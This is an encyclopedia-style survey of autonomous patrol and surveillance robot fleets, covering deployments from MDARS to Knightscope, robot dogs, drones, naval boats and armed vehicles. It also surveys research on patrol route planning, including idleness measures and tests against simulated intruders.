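# Safety of autonomous patrol and surveillance robot fleets

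## Patrol fleets and where they work

A patrol fleet is a group of robots, under one operator or control system, that repeatedly visit places in an area to watch for intruders, hazards or faults. The robots may roll, walk, fly or float. The United States Army and Navy began work on such a system for their warehouses in 1989. Security companies, police forces and navies now run patrol robots in ammunition depots, shopping centres, housing and busy shipping lanes. The robots usually have a remote supervisor, a person who watches several of them and steps in when one signals for help or raises an alarm.

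Engineers distinguish between the safety and the security of patrol robots. Safety concerns harm that the robots cause, as when one knocks over a pedestrian or a drone falls onto a car, while security concerns harm that they fail to prevent, as when a burglar walks past unseen. Improving one often weakens the other. For example, a robot that stops whenever a person comes within two metres will hurt almost nobody, but an intruder can keep it from moving by standing next to it.

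A robot's controller is the software that turns sensor data and instructions into the robot's next action, from choosing a destination to steering a wheel or placing a foot. A learned controller's behaviour comes from training on data or simulated experience, not from rules written by engineers. This difference matters for assurance, the planned work that gives justified confidence that a system meets its requirements. Engineers can start checking a written rule by reading it, but a learned controller has only a large set of trained numbers to inspect, so confidence in it has to come from testing, mathematical analysis, or other software that keeps it within limits.

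Makers call nearly every patrol robot "AI-powered", but the label does not specify which parts of the robot use machine learning. Perception software detects people and vehicles in camera images. A motion controller steers the wheels or, in a legged robot, produces the gait (the pattern of leg movements). A higher-level planner decides where the robot goes next. Any of the three can be learned while the others are not, and they fail in different ways. Poor perception misses an intruder or reports one who does not exist, a poor gait makes a heavy machine fall on the stairs, and a poor choice of route leaves part of the site unwatched.

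Much of what companies sell as a fleet is a group of robots that share a console but don't coordinate. Robots share a console when one screen displays and controls them all. They coordinate only when one robot changes its movements because of what another has done or seen, for example by skipping a gate that its neighbour has just checked.

### MDARS, 1989 to 2010

The Mobile Detection Assessment Response System (MDARS), a joint Army and Navy program, began as a way to supplement a shrinking guard force. It used indoor robots in warehouses and outdoor vehicles in storage yards, and soon also used the robots to read radio tags on valuable stock and report anything out of place. *Early User Appraisal of the MDARS Interior Robot* (Laird, Everett and colleagues, 1999) describes the first long trial in a working warehouse, at Anniston Army Depot in Alabama from March to October 1998.

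The Anniston robot had a three-wheeled base from Cybermotion, a company in Virginia. It used sonar to navigate and avoid obstacles, and a dish on top rotated infrared and microwave sensors once a second to detect intruders. Engineers programmed all of its navigation by hand, writing a sequence of instructions for each stretch of aisle that steered the robot by landmarks such as walls or rows of crates. Laird and colleagues called this work tedious and time-consuming. Preparing the site and installing the system took 13 months, from January 1997 to February 1998.

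The robot's faults were mostly small and physical. During normal work, warehouse staff left some crates between six inches and a foot further from the aisle than usual. The robot treated the difference as an error in its own position, angled towards the crates to correct it, and then halted at the next crates in the row, which were in their usual place. A forklift backed into a support column that carried a reflective marker and shifted it by about five inches, with a similar result. Cracks in the concrete floor jolted the robot hard enough to trip its safety bumper switches, and each time it stopped until someone at the console pressed a button. After several months of reliable work, the robot also began to report intruders, with high certainty, in an empty aisle. The engineers traced this to dust from worn electrical brushes, which had settled on a circuit board and was shorting it.

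After the navigation faults, the robot stopped moving. On a warehouse floor, this is a safe state, a condition the robot can enter after a fault in which it no longer endangers anyone. However, stopping reduced security because a stopped robot guards only the spot where it stands. Other kinds of patrol robot cannot reach a safe state as easily.

The console at Anniston could command up to 32 robots, but in the trial a single robot patrolled the central bay, and only during working hours. At night it sat on its charger while fixed motion sensors guarded the building. The team later added a second robot to cover weekends and to stand in if the first one broke down. In seven demonstrations for visiting officials, the console displayed four robots, two of them simulated. Anniston therefore tested one or two real robots over eight months, so it was not a trial of a 32-robot system.

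Any coordination among the robots took place in the host computer's software. The host polled the robots, sent each its path, and opened a control display for a guard when something unusual happened. The robots answered the host's queries but never initiated messages, so they could not communicate with one another.

*Command and Control for Mixed Manned and Unmanned Security Forces* (Carroll, Gilbreath and colleagues, 2003) claims a higher capacity for the same control system, with one guard able to oversee up to 255 vehicles and sensors. The paper calls this number theoretical because computing power and radio bandwidth run out first. The console could display live video from four vehicles at once.

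According to the same paper, when an MDARS vehicle reached its destination, the host picked another point at random and sent the vehicle there along a path that engineers had defined in advance. This continued until an alarm occurred or a guard took over. Users wanted more control, so the developers added missions, which are scripts of commands for one vehicle, and duty rosters, which schedule the whole fleet by day and hour. In one of their examples, a vehicle patrols at random in the north-east of a base at nine on a Tuesday evening while another checks inventory in the south-west. A person worked out this division of labour beforehand and typed it into a text file. The Army also sought vehicles that move randomly through designated patrol areas with no operator action beyond starting the system, according to a December 2004 procurement notice in SAM Daily (2004), a digest of federal contracting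 notices.

Four outdoor vehicles went to Hawthorne Army Depot in Nevada in October 2004. Army evaluators tested them there in several intensive periods, and between tests the depot's own staff used them as part of daily security. The people responsible for the programme initially reported that the vehicles improved the depot's protection and spared soldiers the first approach to an incident, but said only that they could "potentially" reduce staffing. They were assessing their own programme, which is a reason to treat their report as an early impression more than a measurement.

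The next user was civilian. According to the US Department of Energy's *HSS Helps Pioneer "Robot" Patrol Technology*, the first of three MDARS robots started work on 30 September 2010 at the Nevada National Security Site, a large and remote federal nuclear site. The department, which bought the robots, estimated at the start that it would avoid more than $6 million in infrastructure spending and $1 million a year in guard and maintenance costs. Security Magazine, relaying the official announcement, reported that the robot makes random patrols and needs an operator only to assess what it finds. The article calls the robot both autonomous and remotely operated from a command centre. Both descriptions are fair, because the robot drives itself on routine patrols while a person remains in charge of it.

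These vehicles drove at up to 20 miles per hour. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so at top speed a vehicle carries about 44 times as much energy as it would at a walking pace of three miles per hour. Remote desert roads keep the vehicles away from people, and a fence contributes more to the safety of this kind of patrol than any onboard software.

### Knightscope and the problem of counting robots

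In 2014 Robohub's *american nuclear materials storage site guarded by robots* predicted that defence contractors would soon adapt their MDARS-like machines for the civilian market, and listed schools, malls, car parks and stadiums among the ideal places for them. Knightscope, a newcomer from California, became the best-known company in those places. Its K5 is a wheeled outdoor robot about the height of a person.

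Knightscope calls the K5 fully autonomous, meaning it needs no human intervention to operate, in a company announcement reproduced in RoboticsTomorrow's *More AI-Powered K5 Robots Deployed in Washington* (2024). The announcement covers one K5 for a casino and another for a security firm. The claim is true in the sense that nobody drives the robot with a joystick, but people are still part of the service. A summary of the company's March 2025 filing, in edgar.tools' *Knightscope, Inc*, lists a monitoring service with humans in the loop and a network operations tool among its products.

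The number of robots is harder to determine because Knightscope's category of "autonomous security robots" includes stationary units, according to the filing summary. For example, the four robots in the press notice *Knightscope deploys four new security robots at three locations*, published by SecurityInfoWatch, are three K1 Hemispheres, which are fixed devices, and one K5, which can patrol.

Knightscope's older filings gave the number of machines in its network. IPVM, a trade publication that covers video surveillance, compared those filings with the company's targets and found 36 machines at the end of 2017, 52 a year later and 53 in the middle of 2019. At the end of 2016, Knightscope had been aiming for more than 1,500 in service in 2019. These figures are seven years old, but they remain useful because the company's current total combines machines with agents. Knightscope's *CEO Letter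 · Q1 2026* (2026) reports "more than 10,000 Machines & Agents in Network" across 434 clients in 42 states.

The 10,000 units cannot mostly be patrol robots. Knightscope's investor page lists revenue of $6.0 million for the same quarter, or about $200 a month per unit, which would hardly cover a mobile robot's upkeep, let alone its rent. The company also sells emergency phones, call boxes and blue-light towers, and products like these are more likely to account for such a large total. Neither the total nor the client list shows how many K5s are on patrol today.

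The letter also claims more than 4.4 million autonomous hours, equal to roughly 500 machines running day and night for a year. That is a respectable amount of experience if the robots were moving. If the total includes stationary units, as the robot count does, much of it doesn't show whether a moving robot avoids people. In 2016, a K5 ran into a small child at a Californian shopping centre, and only hours from moving robots can be weighed against a collision like that.

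Knightscope's claims do not show that a K5 learned where to go, or that two K5s at one site divide the ground between them. The company describes its detection software as AI-driven, so the learning it describes is in perception. The same applies to the planned K7, a four-wheeled robot for fence lines, logistics yards and industrial sites. SecurityInfoWatch's *Knightscope Introduces K7 Autonomous Security Robot for Wide-Area Outdoor Patrol* reported that limited production would begin in the second half of 2026, and the company promised in its letter to show the robot at a trade fair in September. The K7 has no service record yet.

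### Robot dogs and other machines among people

Four-legged robots are now also used for patrols because they can climb kerbs and stairs that stop a K5. Asylon, a Pennsylvania company, offers patrols by robot dogs and drones, which its own staff monitor from a remote operations centre. The dogs are Boston Dynamics Spot robots fitted with Asylon's cameras and radios. Most of Asylon's customers are industrial and logistics sites that are fenced off from the public.

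The Spot robots that Asylon's customers get have a partly learned gait and a route chosen by a person. Boston Dynamics said in 2024 that part of Spot's walking controller came from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error for a reward, so a learned component influences where the robot places its feet. In the standard patrol function, a person first drives the robot round the site, the software records the path, and the robot later repeats it on a schedule. The use of one operations centre for many robots is evidence that they share a console, but it does not establish that they coordinate.

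Robot dogs also patrol apartment complexes in Atlanta. Their tasks resemble those in a logistics yard, but the people nearby are residents, some of them children, who did not take a job involving robots and were not trained to behave around them. A robot that falls on an outdoor staircase here can injure someone, while in an empty yard it would damage only itself. It is not yet known whether these dogs coordinate, or which of their layers are learned apart from the usual recognition of people in video. The software of such machines is also a concern, because security researchers have found serious flaws in robots from Unitree, a large Chinese maker of robot dogs.

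In Singapore, the security company Certis has used a wheeled robot at Jewel, the shopping complex at Changi Airport, since about 2019. The robot's tasks include recording vehicles that wait illegally at the kerb. Certis sells robots, cameras and human guards as one service directed from a common control centre, but this does not prove that the robots plan their rounds together.

The most recent example comes from Moscow. Q Group («Кью Групп») has written a system for running several robot dogs at once, and is one of the few makers to advertise the control of several robots as the product itself. Kommersant's *В Москве испытают робособак для патрулирования объектов инфраструктуры* reported in August 2026 that demonstration trials would take place at the end of that month in the Lomonosov technology cluster. The system had already been tested at a robot-testing centre in Skolkovo and piloted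 at a state academy. Depending on the model, a dog works for up to five hours without charging and covers up to ten kilometres.

The operator draws a digital map, sets the route and places checkpoints on it, and the system can store up to 20 maps, according to the Russian news item *Российская компания разработала систему управления робособаками* (2026). The robot then walks the route, avoids obstacles and uses AI and computer vision to look for trespassers, vandalism, smoking and bad parking. If it finds a person in a forbidden zone, it approaches and plays a spoken warning or opens an audio link to the operator, according to Sostav's *В Москве робособаки начнут патрулировать склады и стройплощадки*. Manual control always takes priority over automatic control.

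That last behaviour matters for safety because most ground robots reduce risk by keeping their distance from people, whereas this one deliberately approaches somebody who may be frightened, drunk or hostile. CNews' *Робособаки выйдут на патрулирование Москвы* (2026) reports that the system will "coordinate" several robots, but the other reports mention only simultaneous control. The more cautious interpretation is that the robots share a control console but don't coordinate with one another, since an operator who sets each route by hand doesn't need them to, and there is no description of how one dog's patrol alters another's.

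### In the air and on the water

Police departments in the United States have adopted drones that launch from docks, weatherproof rooftop boxes where the aircraft charge between flights. Chula Vista, California, began sending drones to emergency calls in 2018, at first with a pilot on the roof, and many departments have followed. Most of these drones fall just outside the definition of a patrol fleet because they fly to the address of a call rather than returning repeatedly to a list of places. The same hardware can also fly a regular round, as Asylon's drones do over its customers' sites. A police drone steadies itself and follows a course automatically, while a remote pilot remains responsible for the flight. The destination comes from a caller and a dispatcher rather than a trained model.

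Unlike the machines described so far, a drone cannot stop and stay where it is indefinitely. It can hover until its battery runs down, but then it must land, and after a motor failure it may be unable to control where it comes down. It also shares low-altitude airspace with police, medical and news helicopters, whose crews have much less time to avoid a drone than a pedestrian has to step around a stalled K5.

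A patrol boat that shuts off its engine stays afloat but drifts, which makes it an obstacle in a shipping lane. In early 2025, Singapore's navy began sending uncrewed patrol boats into the Singapore Strait, one of the busiest waterways in the world. Operators ashore supervise the boats, and software on board steers them clear of other vessels. These are operational patrols among crewed traffic, but the boats are far less autonomous than a flotilla that divides up a search area without human direction. Experiments with larger groups have led to accidents, including a collision between two drone boats during a US Navy test off California in 2025.

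### Armed patrols

By 2003, the MDARS developers had already connected less-than-lethal munitions to the control system as another networked device, and Carroll and colleagues anticipated vehicles with lethal and less-than-lethal weapons. The US Air Force later sponsored a concept demonstration in which an MDARS vehicle worked with a smaller, faster, armed vehicle. The robots remained unarmed in service. When a website claimed that the Nevada vehicles carried missiles, the DOE denied this in its account and listed their equipment as radar, cameras and audio devices.

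Israel's army has run uncrewed vehicles along the Gaza border since the late 2000s, beginning with the Guardium, a small vehicle that carried cameras and other sensors. In 2021 it presented the Jaguar, a six-wheeled successor with a machine gun. The Jaguar can drive its patrol largely by itself, but a remote soldier aims and fires the gun, seeing the target only through the vehicle's sensors. A mistaken detection in a shopping centre wastes a guard's time, but on this border a person could be shot unless the gunner recognises the mistake from video within a few seconds. Public accounts do not establish that the Jaguar uses machine learning to choose routes or that the vehicles coordinate with each other.

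### Deployments ranked by possible harm

How much damage a failure can do depends on the energy or weapon the robot carries, who is nearby, and whether stopping the robot helps. Ranked by the worst plausible outcome of a single failure, fenced sites come lowest, followed by places open to the public, air and water shared with crewed craft, and finally armed patrols. This ranking does not account for how often failures happen, and bumps and falls in shopping centres may well outnumber mid-air collisions for years to come. A ranking by security risk would also be different, because an intruder whom a robot misses at a nuclear site could do far more harm than one it misses in a car park, even though the nuclear site is the safer place to run the robot.

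Most current fleets use machine learning for perception, and some robot dogs use it to control their gait. Where it is known how routes are chosen, a person, a script, an emergency call or a random draw determines them. The evidence does not suggest that any fleet uses a learned controller to choose routes.

| Setting and worst plausible failure | Deployment | Status and numbers | Coordination | What is learned | Who or what chooses the route |
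|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced site: a robot strikes a worker | MDARS, Anniston | Eight-month trial, 1998; one robot, later two | None between robots; central host | Nothing in navigation | Engineers' hand-written paths |
| Fenced site | MDARS, Hawthorne | Evaluation in daily use from October 2004; four vehicles | Central host and schedule | None established | Random draw or script, on fixed paths |
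| Fenced site | MDARS, Nevada | In service from September 2010; first of three | Shared command centre | None established | Random patrol |
| Fenced site | Asylon robot dogs | In service; number not established | Shared operations centre | Perception; part of the gait | A person, in Spot's standard patrol function |
| Mostly fenced sites | Knightscope K7 | Planned; limited production due in late 2026 | Not established | Perception | Not established |
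| Public place: a robot hits, trips or falls on a passer-by | Knightscope K5 | In service; current number not established (53 machines of all kinds in mid-2019) | Not established | Perception | Not established |
| Public place | Robot dogs, Atlanta apartments | In service; number not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Public place | Certis, Singapore | In service from about 2019; number not established | Shared control centre | Not established | Not established |
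| Warehouses, building sites and car parks | Q Group robot dogs, Moscow | Pilot done; demonstration announced for August 2026 | Several robots on one system; more is unproven | Perception | Operator |
| Shared airspace: collision with a helicopter, or a fall onto people | Police drones from docks | In service at many US departments | Mostly a shared control room | Not established | Emergency call and dispatcher |
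| Shared waters: collision with a crewed vessel | Singapore navy patrol boats | In service from early 2025 | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Armed patrol: a person shot in error | Jaguar, Gaza border | Presented in 2021; number not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

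## How patrol routes are planned, and what an observant intruder can exploit

For more than twenty years, researchers have looked for better ways to plan patrols than setting routes by hand or choosing at random. They judge each method mainly by how long it leaves places unvisited.

### Idleness, and a ring of twelve posts

Planners first reduce a site to a patrol graph, a map that keeps only the points robots must visit and the routes between them. Each route has a travel time, which may differ by direction. The idleness of a point is the time since any robot last visited it. If the last visit to point v took place at time L(v), its idleness at time t is

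I(v, t) = t − L(v).

A point's idleness is the time since a robot last arrived there. In *Distributed Algorithm with Emergent Area Partitioning and Base Station's Situation Awareness* (Kobayashi, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026), a visit counts once the robot comes within a set distance of the point, whether or not its sensors would detect anyone there.

Planners can minimize either mean idleness, averaged over all points and the whole patrol, or maximum idleness, the longest that any point goes unvisited. The mean can be low even if robots reach a remote gate only once an hour. Since an intruder needs only one gate, the maximum is usually the better measure of security.

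Suppose twelve guard posts stand on a ring, 60 seconds' drive apart, so a full lap takes 720 seconds. Three evenly spaced robots drive round it in the same direction, so a robot reaches each post every 720 / 3 = 240 seconds. If one robot breaks down and the other two carry on as before, the longest gap between visits doubles to 480 seconds. If the two space themselves evenly again, the gap is 720 / 2 = 360 seconds.

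| Situation on the ring | Worst idleness | Mean idleness | Time to spare for an intruder who needs 300 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three robots, evenly spaced | 240 s | 120 s | None; a robot always arrives first |
| One robot fails, the others carry on | 480 s | 200 s | 180 s |
| The two remaining robots re-space | 360 s | 180 s | 60 s |

Before the failure, an intruder who needed 300 seconds at a post, perhaps to cut through a lock, did not have enough time between robot visits. After it, he can start as soon as a robot has passed and finish before the next one arrives. Re-spacing the robots shortens the gap between visits but still leaves him enough time. Mean idleness is a poor warning of this risk because it rises by only two thirds while the worst idleness doubles.

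The two remaining robots could close the opening by driving 20 per cent faster, which would cut the lap to 600 seconds and the wait between visits to 300. But they would carry 44 per cent more kinetic energy into any collision, so restoring security this way would reduce safety.

### One tour, or a part for each robot

In central methods, a single computer plans for the whole fleet. The robots on the ring follow one of the two main central methods, in which the computer finds the shortest tour through all the points and spaces the robots evenly along it. If each of k robots takes T seconds to complete the tour, the worst idleness (the longest any point goes without a visit) is T / k seconds.

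Yann Chevaleyre proved in 2004 that a single robot can do no better than repeat the shortest tour. Finding that tour is the travelling salesman problem, and no known method solves every large case quickly. But standard algorithms guarantee a tour at most 50 per cent longer than the shortest, and they can come as close to the shortest as desired when the robots drive in straight lines across open ground.

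The other central method, partition, divides the graph among the robots. On the ring, each robot would get four neighbouring posts and shuttle back and forth along them, taking 180 seconds each way. It would visit the posts at the ends of its stretch every 360 seconds, compared with every 240 seconds on the shared tour. A breakdown is also worse under partition, because the failed robot's four posts get no visits until somebody reassigns them.

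The answer reverses on a straight fence line. If all points on the line are equally important, the best plan gives each robot its own stretch to drive up and down, according to a 2020 proof described in *Minimizing Worst-Case Weighted Latency for Multi-Robot Persistent Monitoring* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

They also describe a small site where neither method works best. Three posts form a triangle with sides one minute long, and a fourth post lies five minutes from the nearest of them. A single tour takes 13 minutes, so three robots sharing it would visit each post every 4 minutes 20 seconds. Giving each robot its own part of the site cuts the longest gap between visits to two minutes. The best plan stations one robot at the remote post and sends the other two round the triangle, evenly spaced, which cuts the longest gap to 90 seconds.

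In *On Cyclic Solutions to the Min-Max Latency Multi-Robot Patrolling Problem*, Afshani, Buchin and colleagues (2022) studied mixed plans like this one. The planner sorts the points into groups, assigns one or more robots to each group, and spaces those robots evenly around the group's shortest tour. With k robots, the best mixed plan's worst idleness is at most 2(1 − 1/k) times that of the best plan of any kind. This factor is 1 for two robots, so the best mixed plan is optimal. It is 4/3 for three robots and approaches 2 as the fleet grows. Afshani and colleagues conjecture that the best mixed plan is also optimal for larger fleets, but they did not prove it.

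A repeating patrol can easily come within a factor of 2 of the best possible patrol. If the best patrol visits every point at least once every L seconds, the robots can follow it for L seconds, go back the way they came, and repeat, which visits every point at least once every 2L seconds. Most of the paper is about getting the factor below 2, which is hard partly because an optimal patrol need not follow any pattern. For example, two robots at opposite corners of a square can both move clockwise or both move anticlockwise at each step, choosing the direction arbitrarily each time, and every corner still gets a visit on every second step.

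### Why a repeating patrol is nearly as good as any other

Endless patterns like the one on the square raise the possibility that planners lose something by considering only patrols that repeat. Mallya, Sinha and Vachhani (2025), in *ε-Optimal Multi-Agent Patrol using Recurrent Strategy*, proved that they lose almost nothing. The proof has three steps:

1. Start with any patrol, however irregular, and delay departures slightly so that each one falls on the tick of a clock that ticks every D seconds.
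2. At the ticks, the robots can be in only finitely many positions and the points can have only finitely many idleness values. The whole situation must therefore recur at some moment. The stretch between two identical situations can run for ever as a loop, with the robots sometimes swapping roles from one lap to the next.
3. Only finitely many such loops stay below a given level of idleness, so one of them must be the best.

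The delays raise idleness by at most a factor of 1 + ε, where ε = D(1/w + 2/m). Here w is the shortest travel time between two points, and m is the smallest nonzero idleness of any point when a robot arrives somewhere. On the ring both are 60 seconds, so a clock that ticks every second gives an ε of 5 per cent. A finer clock makes ε smaller. Unlike the factor for mixed plans, ε does not depend on the number of robots.

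In simulations with 5 to 10 robots on six maps of real campuses, the increase stayed well below this kind of limit. In one case, five robots on a city block had a peak average idleness of 949 seconds with the original patrol and 1,061 seconds with the repeating version, which used a three-second clock. The theory allowed up to 1,510 seconds. But the method converts an existing patrol, so the loop will be poor if that patrol is poor. The proof shows that a near-optimal loop exists but gives no practical way to find one on a large map.

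Wang and colleagues similarly showed, without the clock, that some repeating patrol comes as close as desired to the lowest possible worst idleness. They measure performance only after a starting period, since robots that all leave from one base need time to spread out. On their four-post site, the first visit to the remote post takes almost five minutes, even under a plan that later achieves a worst idleness of 90 seconds. Leaving out the start is reasonable for a long monitoring mission, but a security operator cannot ignore it, because an intruder may choose to act just after a shift change or a restart.

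Wang and colleagues also multiply each point's idleness by a weight, so that some points matter more than others. This makes the problem harder, and even a single robot may do better by leaving the shortest tour to revisit an important gate.

None of these proofs includes an intruder who watches and adapts. This is a large omission for a security fleet, because a repeating patrol is also the easiest for an intruder to learn.

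### Robots that decide for themselves

A failed robot, a changed map or an extra robot can also invalidate routes that a central computer worked out in advance (Ward, Richards and Hunt, 2025, *Practical Handling of Dynamic Environments in Decentralised Multi-Robot Patrol*). In a decentralised fleet, each robot decides for itself from what it senses and hears from others. It usually picks its next point when it reaches the current one. Three kinds of rule for making this choice are common.

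Under expected-idleness rules, a robot chooses its next post by weighing how long each post will have gone unvisited when it arrives against the travel time. One simple way is to divide the first by the second and choose the highest score. Suppose one post is 60 seconds away and was last visited 100 seconds ago, while another is 120 seconds away and was last visited 150 seconds ago. When the robot arrives, they will have gone unvisited for 160 and 270 seconds, which gives scores of about 2.7 and 2.3, so it goes to the nearer post. If a teammate announces that it will reach the nearer post in 20 seconds, the expected time unvisited there falls to 40 seconds and the score to about 0.7, so the robot goes to the farther post instead.

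Bayesian rules use probabilities instead of a fixed score. The robot estimates how suitable each neighbouring point is as its next stop and revises the estimate as new information comes in. Some versions keep learning from experience during the patrol.

In an auction, robots bid for points to visit. Each bid reflects how much travel the visit would require, and the point goes to the robot best placed to visit it. A central computer can run the auction, or the robots can settle it among themselves.

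All three rules let a fleet start work without calculated routes and keep working after a robot fails, but they usually offer no general guarantee about worst idleness. For robots following a tour, an engineer can calculate it by dividing the tour's length by the number of robots. There is no similar calculation for a team whose moves depend on many local choices, so the evidence for these rules comes largely from simulation.

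Ward and colleagues tested such rules under changing travel times by simulating teams of 1 to 16 robots that used a Bayesian rule, an expected-idleness rule or a neural network. When travel on randomly chosen routes slowed to a tenth of its normal speed for long periods, average idleness rose to between 2.5 and 4.3 times its usual level. Perfect knowledge of every delay reduced this by only about 30 per cent for the Bayesian and expected-idleness rules, so most of the added idleness came from the slow routes themselves.

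In a second simulation, based on predicted road traffic in Bristol, perfect knowledge improved performance by just 1.8 per cent, because congestion slowed all the roads together and rarely changed the best next choice. Wrong maps also hardly increased idleness until the errors in the robots' travel times averaged about 32 per cent. A decentralised fleet may therefore make sensible choices in bad conditions and still visit places too rarely.

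Decentralised fleets are also hard for people to predict. Kobayashi and colleagues give this as one reason why real uses of multi-robot systems remain limited. They explain that the robots coordinate through local exchanges that operators usually cannot see, so a supervisor may notice harmful behaviour late. Their rule gives each robot a growing priority to report to the base station. When two robots meet, the one that contacted the base more recently takes over the other's reports. In simulations of a large field without obstacles, some robots came to patrol the far areas while others stayed closer to the base and relayed their reports.

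Kobayashi and colleagues therefore measure how old the base station's information is, separately from idleness. For example, suppose the three robots on the ring can reach their supervisor only by short-range radio at post 1. A robot inspects post 2 a minute after leaving post 1, then must drive another 660 seconds before it can report. The next report on post 2 arrives 240 seconds after that. The supervisor's information about post 2 can thus be 900 seconds old, even though robots visit every post at least every 240 seconds. Evenly spaced robots driving the same way never meet, so they cannot relay messages to each other over short-range radio.

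### What an intruder learns from a fixed route

In *Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling* (2014, first published in 2011), Agmon, Kaminka and Kraus use a fence to show why frequent visits may not be enough. Four robots patrol a closed fence 100 metres long at one metre per second. When they are evenly spaced, one passes each point every 25 seconds, which is the shortest interval any arrangement can guarantee. An intruder who needs 20 seconds to climb over can succeed every time by starting just after a robot passes, using only a watch.

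How much a patrol can do about this depends on the intruder's time t and the gap d between one robot and the next, also measured in time:

- If t is at least d, a fixed patrol catches everyone, and randomness adds nothing. The intact ring is in this position, with t = 300 and d = 240.
- If t is less than about half of d, some stretch of the perimeter is out of reach for the robots on both sides, even if they turn round at once. An intruder who knows where they are always gets through.
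- Between these limits, a fixed patrol leaves a certain opening, but robots that sometimes turn back have some chance of catching him anywhere. The ring with two re-spaced robots falls here, with t = 300 and d = 360.

For the middle case, Agmon and colleagues designed a patrol in which the robots go straight on with probability p at each step and turn around with probability 1 − p. They assume the intruder fully knows the robots' positions and method and will pick the weakest spot. The best p therefore maximizes the chance of detection at that spot.

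To find the best p, they divide the perimeter into segments that each take one step to cross. A table lists the chance of moving from each segment and direction to every other in a single step. Multiplying the table by itself t times gives the chance that a robot reaches a given segment before the intruder has finished. This chance varies with p. At any given p, the weakest segment is the one with the lowest chance, and the program picks the p that makes this lowest chance as high as possible. The calculation stays manageable because the stretches between robots are all alike.

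In the examples with a gap of 16 segments, the best p was above 0.8, so the robots turned back less than one time in five. The chance of detection at the weakest spot was always above zero. It rose as t approached d and fell as t approached half of d.

Agmon and colleagues proved that robots using this method must stay evenly spaced, so they must all turn at the same moment. The robots can coordinate through a central controller, through reliable radio, or by starting their random-number generators from the same number. That number would have to stay secret, because anyone who had it could predict every turn. Agmon and colleagues left fleets with unreliable communication to future work, although radio links are likely to fail in the emergencies when a patrol matters most.

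Other researchers treat patrol as a game between an attacker and a defender. In a common form, the Stackelberg game, the defender first sets the probability of choosing each patrol route. The attacker observes these probabilities, but doesn't know which route comes next, and chooses the attack that benefits him most. The defender therefore looks for the probabilities that make the attacker's best option as poor as possible. This approach can handle maps on which some targets are worth more than others, but finding the exact solution takes too much computation on large sites. Most such methods handle only one patrolling robot, and the calculation has to start again when the map changes.

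### What randomness costs

Random movement can make coverage much worse. If one robot drives steadily round the ring of twelve posts, it reaches each post every 12 minutes, and the average idleness is 6 minutes. If it instead goes left or right with equal probability at every post, the average interval between visits to a post is still 12 minutes, but half of all returns come after only two minutes and others take far longer, with no upper limit. The long intervals take up most of the time, so average idleness rises to about 24 minutes. The robot also takes 36 minutes on average to reach the post on the opposite side of the ring, compared with 6 by the direct route.

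Not every kind of randomness confuses an intruder, either. The two robots on the square can choose their directions by coin toss without losing coverage, but a robot still arrives at each corner on every second step, so an intruder who counts steps knows exactly how long he has. Randomness confuses him only if it makes the time of the next visit hard to predict.

### An intruder that learns by watching

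Much of this theory assumes an intruder who already knows everything about the patrol. In *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing* (2025), Ward, Bott and colleagues at the University of Bristol asked how well an intruder could do with no prior knowledge and at most an hour to watch. They built a simulated intruder around a small neural network that starts each trial untrained.

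At every moment the network receives three numbers for each point on the map: its idleness and measures of how close the robots are and how fast they are approaching. It predicts whether an attack begun there would succeed, meaning that no robot would visit the point before the attack ended. The simulation can check each prediction by waiting for the length of an attack, so the network trains on what just happened. It spends at least half of the available time learning. It then makes the one attack it is allowed, at the first moment when an attack seems likely to succeed.

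The researchers simulated four patrol strategies: an auction rule (DTAP), an expected-idleness rule (ER), a Bayesian rule (CBLS), and a random patrol. In the random patrol, each robot picked any neighbouring point that no teammate had claimed. They ran every strategy on three maps with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 robots and made 50 one-hour recordings of each combination, or 3,000 in all. The intruder had 5, 20 or 60 minutes in total and needed 30, 90 or 180 seconds for the attack.

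For comparison, they tested an intruder who guesses a time and place at random, one who attacks the first point he sees a robot leave, and one with perfect foresight. The third is only a theoretical limit, because nobody can foresee random choices. An earlier learning model from the same group did no better than guessing in the time allowed.

| Share of attacks that succeeded | Random guess | Enters behind a departing robot | Learns by watching | Perfect foresight |
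|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 robot | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 2 robots | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 4 robots | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| 8 robots | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| 12 robots | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Auction rule (DTAP) | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Expected-idleness rule (ER) | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Bayesian rule (CBLS) | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Random patrol | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

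The success rate of the intruder that learned by watching patrols fell from 91% against one robot to 44% against twelve. Adding robots was less effective against this intruder than against one that guessed. Watching raised the success rate over guessing by 9 percentage points with one robot and by 19 points with twelve, because a larger fleet leaves fewer openings and knowing where they are helps more.

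The learning intruder also did better with more time to watch, succeeding in 60 per cent of five-minute trials and 76 per cent of hour-long ones. Its success fell from 88 per cent for attacks lasting 30 seconds to 49 per cent for those lasting three minutes. Success varied less across the three maps, from 62 to 74 per cent.

The random patrol was the easiest for the learning intruder to defeat, mostly because its robots left large areas empty for long periods rather than because its routes were predictable. An intruder who guessed without learning already beat it 60 per cent of the time. Watching the patrol added 14 points, the same gain as against the Bayesian and expected-idleness rules. Watching helped most against the auction rule, adding 22 points, so that rule was probably the most predictable of the four. It still gave the best protection against the learning intruder because it left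 the fewest openings to begin with.

However, the auction rule's regularity made it vulnerable to an intruder who stepped in behind a departing robot. This intruder succeeded in 57 per cent of attempts against the auction rule, but in only 25 per cent against the random patrol, whose robots often turned straight back. A patrol that does well against one kind of intruder can therefore do badly against another.

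The random patrol in these tests was also crude. Its robots did not keep their spacing, and nobody had tuned its probabilities against an attacker, as Agmon and colleagues did with theirs. Its poor result is evidence against random patrols that sacrifice coverage, but no one has tested whether a carefully optimised random patrol would resist the learning intruder.

The Bristol team then tested the random strategy in an office with three real robots, small wheeled Leo Rovers with laser scanners. The team cut the patrol recordings into 25 windows of 20 minutes and played them to the same simulated intruders. The learning intruder succeeded in 92 per cent of windows when it needed 30 seconds, 84 per cent at 90 seconds and 68 per cent at 180 seconds. Guessing succeeded in 80, 72 and 56 per cent respectively.

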